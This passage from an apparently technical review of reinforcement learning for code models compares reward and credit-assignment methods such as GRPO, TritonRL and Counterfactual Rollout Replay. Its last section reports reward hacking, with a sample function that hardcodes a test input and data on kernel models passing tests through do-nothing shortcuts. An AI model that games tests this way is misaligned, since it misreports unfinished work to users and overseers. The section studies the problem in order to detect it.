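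Batch size, the number of programs in each update, had a large effect on PPO. With 64 programs per update and standardised advantages, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 11.4% on interview problems and 4.6% on competition problems. Larger batches raised these scores to 14.6% and 7.5%. The improvement is consistent with noise being the main obstacle, although larger batches can help for other reasons too.

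### What developers do

In a 2026 study from Meta, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues call reinforcement learning with a reward for passing hidden tests "established". Masud and colleagues, who surveyed more than 50 papers up to December 2025, advise using test results as the main reward and finer signals only to supplement it.

Cursor trained Composer 2 in this way at a large scale, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Composer 2 is a coding agent that works through a task in many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. When a run gets too long, the model summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward goes to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so a clear summary in a run that later fails gets the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure.

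Training raised Composer 2's average score and its score for the best of several attempts, so the model did more than become more consistent on tasks it could already solve. It scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real software issues in several languages. A single reward for the whole attempt is therefore enough to produce a strong coding agent. The Composer 2 report includes no comparison with rewards for smaller parts of an attempt, so it is unclear whether those would have worked better or needed fewer runs.

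*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports similar success with Kimi K2.7 Code. Each run received a single score, equal to the share of required checks it passed, or zero if it broke existing behaviour. After one pass through 1,700 tasks with a variant of GRPO, the model improved from 31.0% to 43.4% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Most of its failed DeepSWE runs before training had been near-misses, in which the agent built most of a feature but, for example, forgot a requirement. A uniform penalty penalises the most good work in such runs, yet training still made these failures less common. However, the score was finer than pass/fail, so a near-miss could earn most of the reward.

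Partial credit does not always help. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found in an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that partial credit made the reward smoother but did not raise the final share of problems solved.

Some developers do not rely on one score for all tokens. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists coarse credit assignment among the obstacles to training agents on long tasks. KwaiKAT used PPO with a critic that estimates values with access to hindsight.

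Better tests and rewards can also matter more than how training divides the reward among tokens. Chambon and colleagues wanted programs that were both correct and fast. Rewarding shorter running times hardly changed the results, because the original tests finished too quickly to separate fast programs from slow ones. They then added larger tests, measured time on separate machines and adjusted GRPO to the noisier reward. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of programs that were correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions rose from 13.7% with ordinary pass/fail training to 30.9% with these changes, none of which identified the tokens that made a program slow.

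### When almost every sample fails

Averaging works only if some programs pass. If the policy passes 1% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one passing program only about 8% of the time. In the other groups, every program gets the same reward, so all GRPO advantages are zero and the model learns nothing.

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports this with DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that refines a whole program in several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. With ten samples per prompt, the model's reward from tests stayed near zero throughout training. More samples would help but require more compute, and the paper argues that stronger models will have the same problem on harder tasks.

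Replacing the test reward with one based on Pylint, a tool that looks for likely errors without running the code, raised DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 53.9% to 67.1%. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the score rose only from 14.9% to 15.5%, so the new reward helped little on the problems where successes were rarest.

Locating errors more precisely within a program doesn't solve this problem by itself. EGCA, for example, distributes a program's GRPO advantage among its tokens, so if that advantage is zero, every token's share is zero too. The model needs new information about how to succeed. KwaiKAT provides some by giving the agent hints about what to inspect, without revealing the solution. On tasks the agent had never solved, the hints raised the pass rate from zero to about 20%. KwaiKAT then rewrites each successful run as if there had been no hint and uses the result as training data.

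### When the decisive token is in the reasoning

Many models now reason at length before they write any code. Suppose a model working on `lis` mistakenly writes in its reasoning that equal numbers may follow one another. After that mistake, the policy almost always writes `>=`, so the operator's advantage is close to zero. Comparing programs or their runs would still locate the error at the operator, and penalising `>=` could teach the model to write code that contradicts its own plan.

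*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasoning and the code separate rewards. It trains an eight-billion-parameter model to write kernels, small programs for graphics processors, in the Triton language, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. The reasoning, called the plan, is rewarded for the speed of the finished kernel, or gets zero if the kernel is incorrect. The code is rewarded only for correctness, because a faithful implementation of a slow plan shouldn't count as a failure. *TritonRL* also multiplies the update for plan tokens by a factor $\alpha$ of 0.1, so that plans change slowly while the model learns to implement them.

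The table shows results from ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, so one percentage point is one task. The second-to-last column counts tasks where a correct kernel was faster than the standard PyTorch version, and the last column counts tasks where it was more than twice as fast.

| Reward | Weight of plan tokens | Correct | Faster | More than twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for speed, code for correctness | 0.1 | 78 | 36 | 13 |
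| Plan for speed, code for correctness | 1 | 71 | 31 | 11 |
| Speed for all tokens | 0.1 | 78 | 33 | 13 |
| Speed for all tokens | 1 | 65 | 33 | 15 |
| Correctness for all tokens | 1 | 70 | 35 | 12 |
| Best of four mixtures for all tokens | 1 | 75 | 35 | 14 |

Each figure in the last row is the best that any of the four mixtures reached, so the figures come from different runs. Woo and colleagues conclude that separate rewards beat every uniform reward, but two of the uniform settings produced more kernels that were over twice as fast.

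Their other experiments suggest that the gain in correctness came more from lowering the weight of the plan tokens than from dividing the rewards. When all tokens received the reward for speed, lowering that weight raised the number of correct tasks from 65 to 78. Switching the code tokens to the reward for correctness then left that number unchanged, though it made three more tasks faster than PyTorch. With full weight on the plan tokens, separate rewards did no better than uniform ones. This would fit the noise model if the plans are long and contain many irrelevant choices, but removing the plan tokens from training lowered the number of correct tasks to 72.

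Neither reward shows which sentence of a plan was decisive. The method also penalises code that faithfully implements an incorrect plan, as in the `lis` example, because its correctness reward is the same whether the error is in the plan or the code.

### Credit across an agent's steps

For a coding agent, the natural unit of credit is a step, such as opening a file or making an edit. *SWE-MILE* (2026) points out that a single reward for the final result doesn't show which steps were useful in a failed run or redundant in a successful one. It describes several remedies, including SWE-Shepherd, which trains a model to score each step, and GraphGPO, which merges many runs into one graph and rewards steps that lead closer to a successful state.

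Counterfactual Rollout Replay (CRR), a method from Li and colleagues, measures the effect of up to four steps in a run, favouring those where the model was uncertain and those that changed files. For each one, it restores the files to their earlier state, has the agent take a different action and lets it finish the task. The step's advantage is $R - R'$, where $R$ is the result of the original run and $R'$ is the result of the alternative. All other steps keep their ordinary GRPO advantage.

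One alternative run gives only a rough estimate, since the difference must be −1, 0 or 1. The estimate is correct on average for a step chosen in advance. But CRR chooses steps based on the completed run and weights them differently from the rest, so the combined update is no longer guaranteed to be correct on average, as it is with uniform credit.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with both methods and tested it on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The first two rows of the table compare the methods at equal numbers of ordinary runs, and the last two at equal training time on the same hardware.

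| Method | Ordinary runs | Hours on eight processors | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24,000 | 23.5 | 36.4% |
| CRR | 24,000 | 40.1 | 41.7% |
| GRPO, extended | 37,824 | 40.1 | 36.7% |

With equal training time, CRR fixed about 25 more bugs than GRPO. GRPO gained almost nothing from 58% more runs, so at this point averaging over more runs helped much less than assigning credit better. This is the clearest evidence that the missing information can limit training in practice, though it concerns whole steps rather than tokens.

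The alternative runs could also have helped by finding more solutions. To test this, the researchers used the same amount of computation for a version that replaced a run with its alternative whenever the alternative did better, then trained with GRPO. This version fixed 34.4% of the bugs, compared with 33.3% for plain GRPO and 36.2% for CRR, so most of CRR's gain came from using the alternatives to assign credit.

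CRR's advantage depends on how many resources it takes to restore and rerun the task. In a single-seed experiment, CRR scored 34.8% when replay took twice as many resources and 33.2% when it took four times as many, compared with 33.4% for GRPO. Replay could easily take that many for tasks that involve slow builds or outside services.

### When the right tokens are the wrong ones to reward

All these methods try to find the tokens that make a program pass its tests. If the program passes without doing the task, those are the wrong tokens to reinforce. Suppose the only test of `lis` with repeated numbers is [1, 3, 3, 5], and the model writes this:

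```
def lis(a):
  if a == [1, 3, 3, 5]:
    return 3
  best = [1] * len(a)
  for i in range(len(a)):
    for j in range(i):
      if a[i] >= a[j]:
        best[i] = max(best[i], best[j] + 1)
  return max(best)
```

The second and third lines turn a failing program into a passing one, so they have a large positive advantage. Uniform credit would also teach the model this trick, but exact credit would teach it faster. Better localisation cannot correct the problem, because the error is in the reward.

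Woo and colleagues measured a similar problem in kernels. The task is to write the computation in Triton, but a program can pass the tests by getting the correct output from PyTorch's existing functions and adding a Triton kernel that does nothing useful. To catch such shortcuts, they added a check that combines fixed rules with the judgement of a large language model. The table shows the share of 100 harder tasks that each model solved in at least one of ten attempts.

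| Model | Without the shortcut check | With the shortcut check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no Triton training | 56% | 0% |
| AutoTriton | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL, first taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 23% |
| TritonRL, first taught by GPT-OSS 120B | 30% | 23% |

AutoTriton, an earlier model, was trained with rewards for passing tests and for correct Triton syntax. It solved nearly every task when judged by the tests alone, but only one when the shortcut check was added.

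The untrained Qwen model also took shortcuts, so they do not come only from training on tests, but that training may have made them more common. AutoTriton's starting model wrote at least one genuine Triton kernel for 49% of these tasks, while AutoTriton did so for only 11%. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the drop, because AutoTriton also had supervised fine-tuning. KernelLLM, which had only supervised fine-tuning, wrote genuine kernels for just 3% of the tasks.

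TritonRL gives no reward to a program that fails the shortcut check. This worked well on the easier tasks, where the check lowered the score of the version taught by DeepSeek-R1 only from 81% to 78%. On the harder tasks, most of that version's apparent successes were still shortcuts, perhaps because its reinforcement learning had used only easier tasks. One language model judges programs in both training and evaluation, so any shortcut it misses would earn a reward and raise the reported score.
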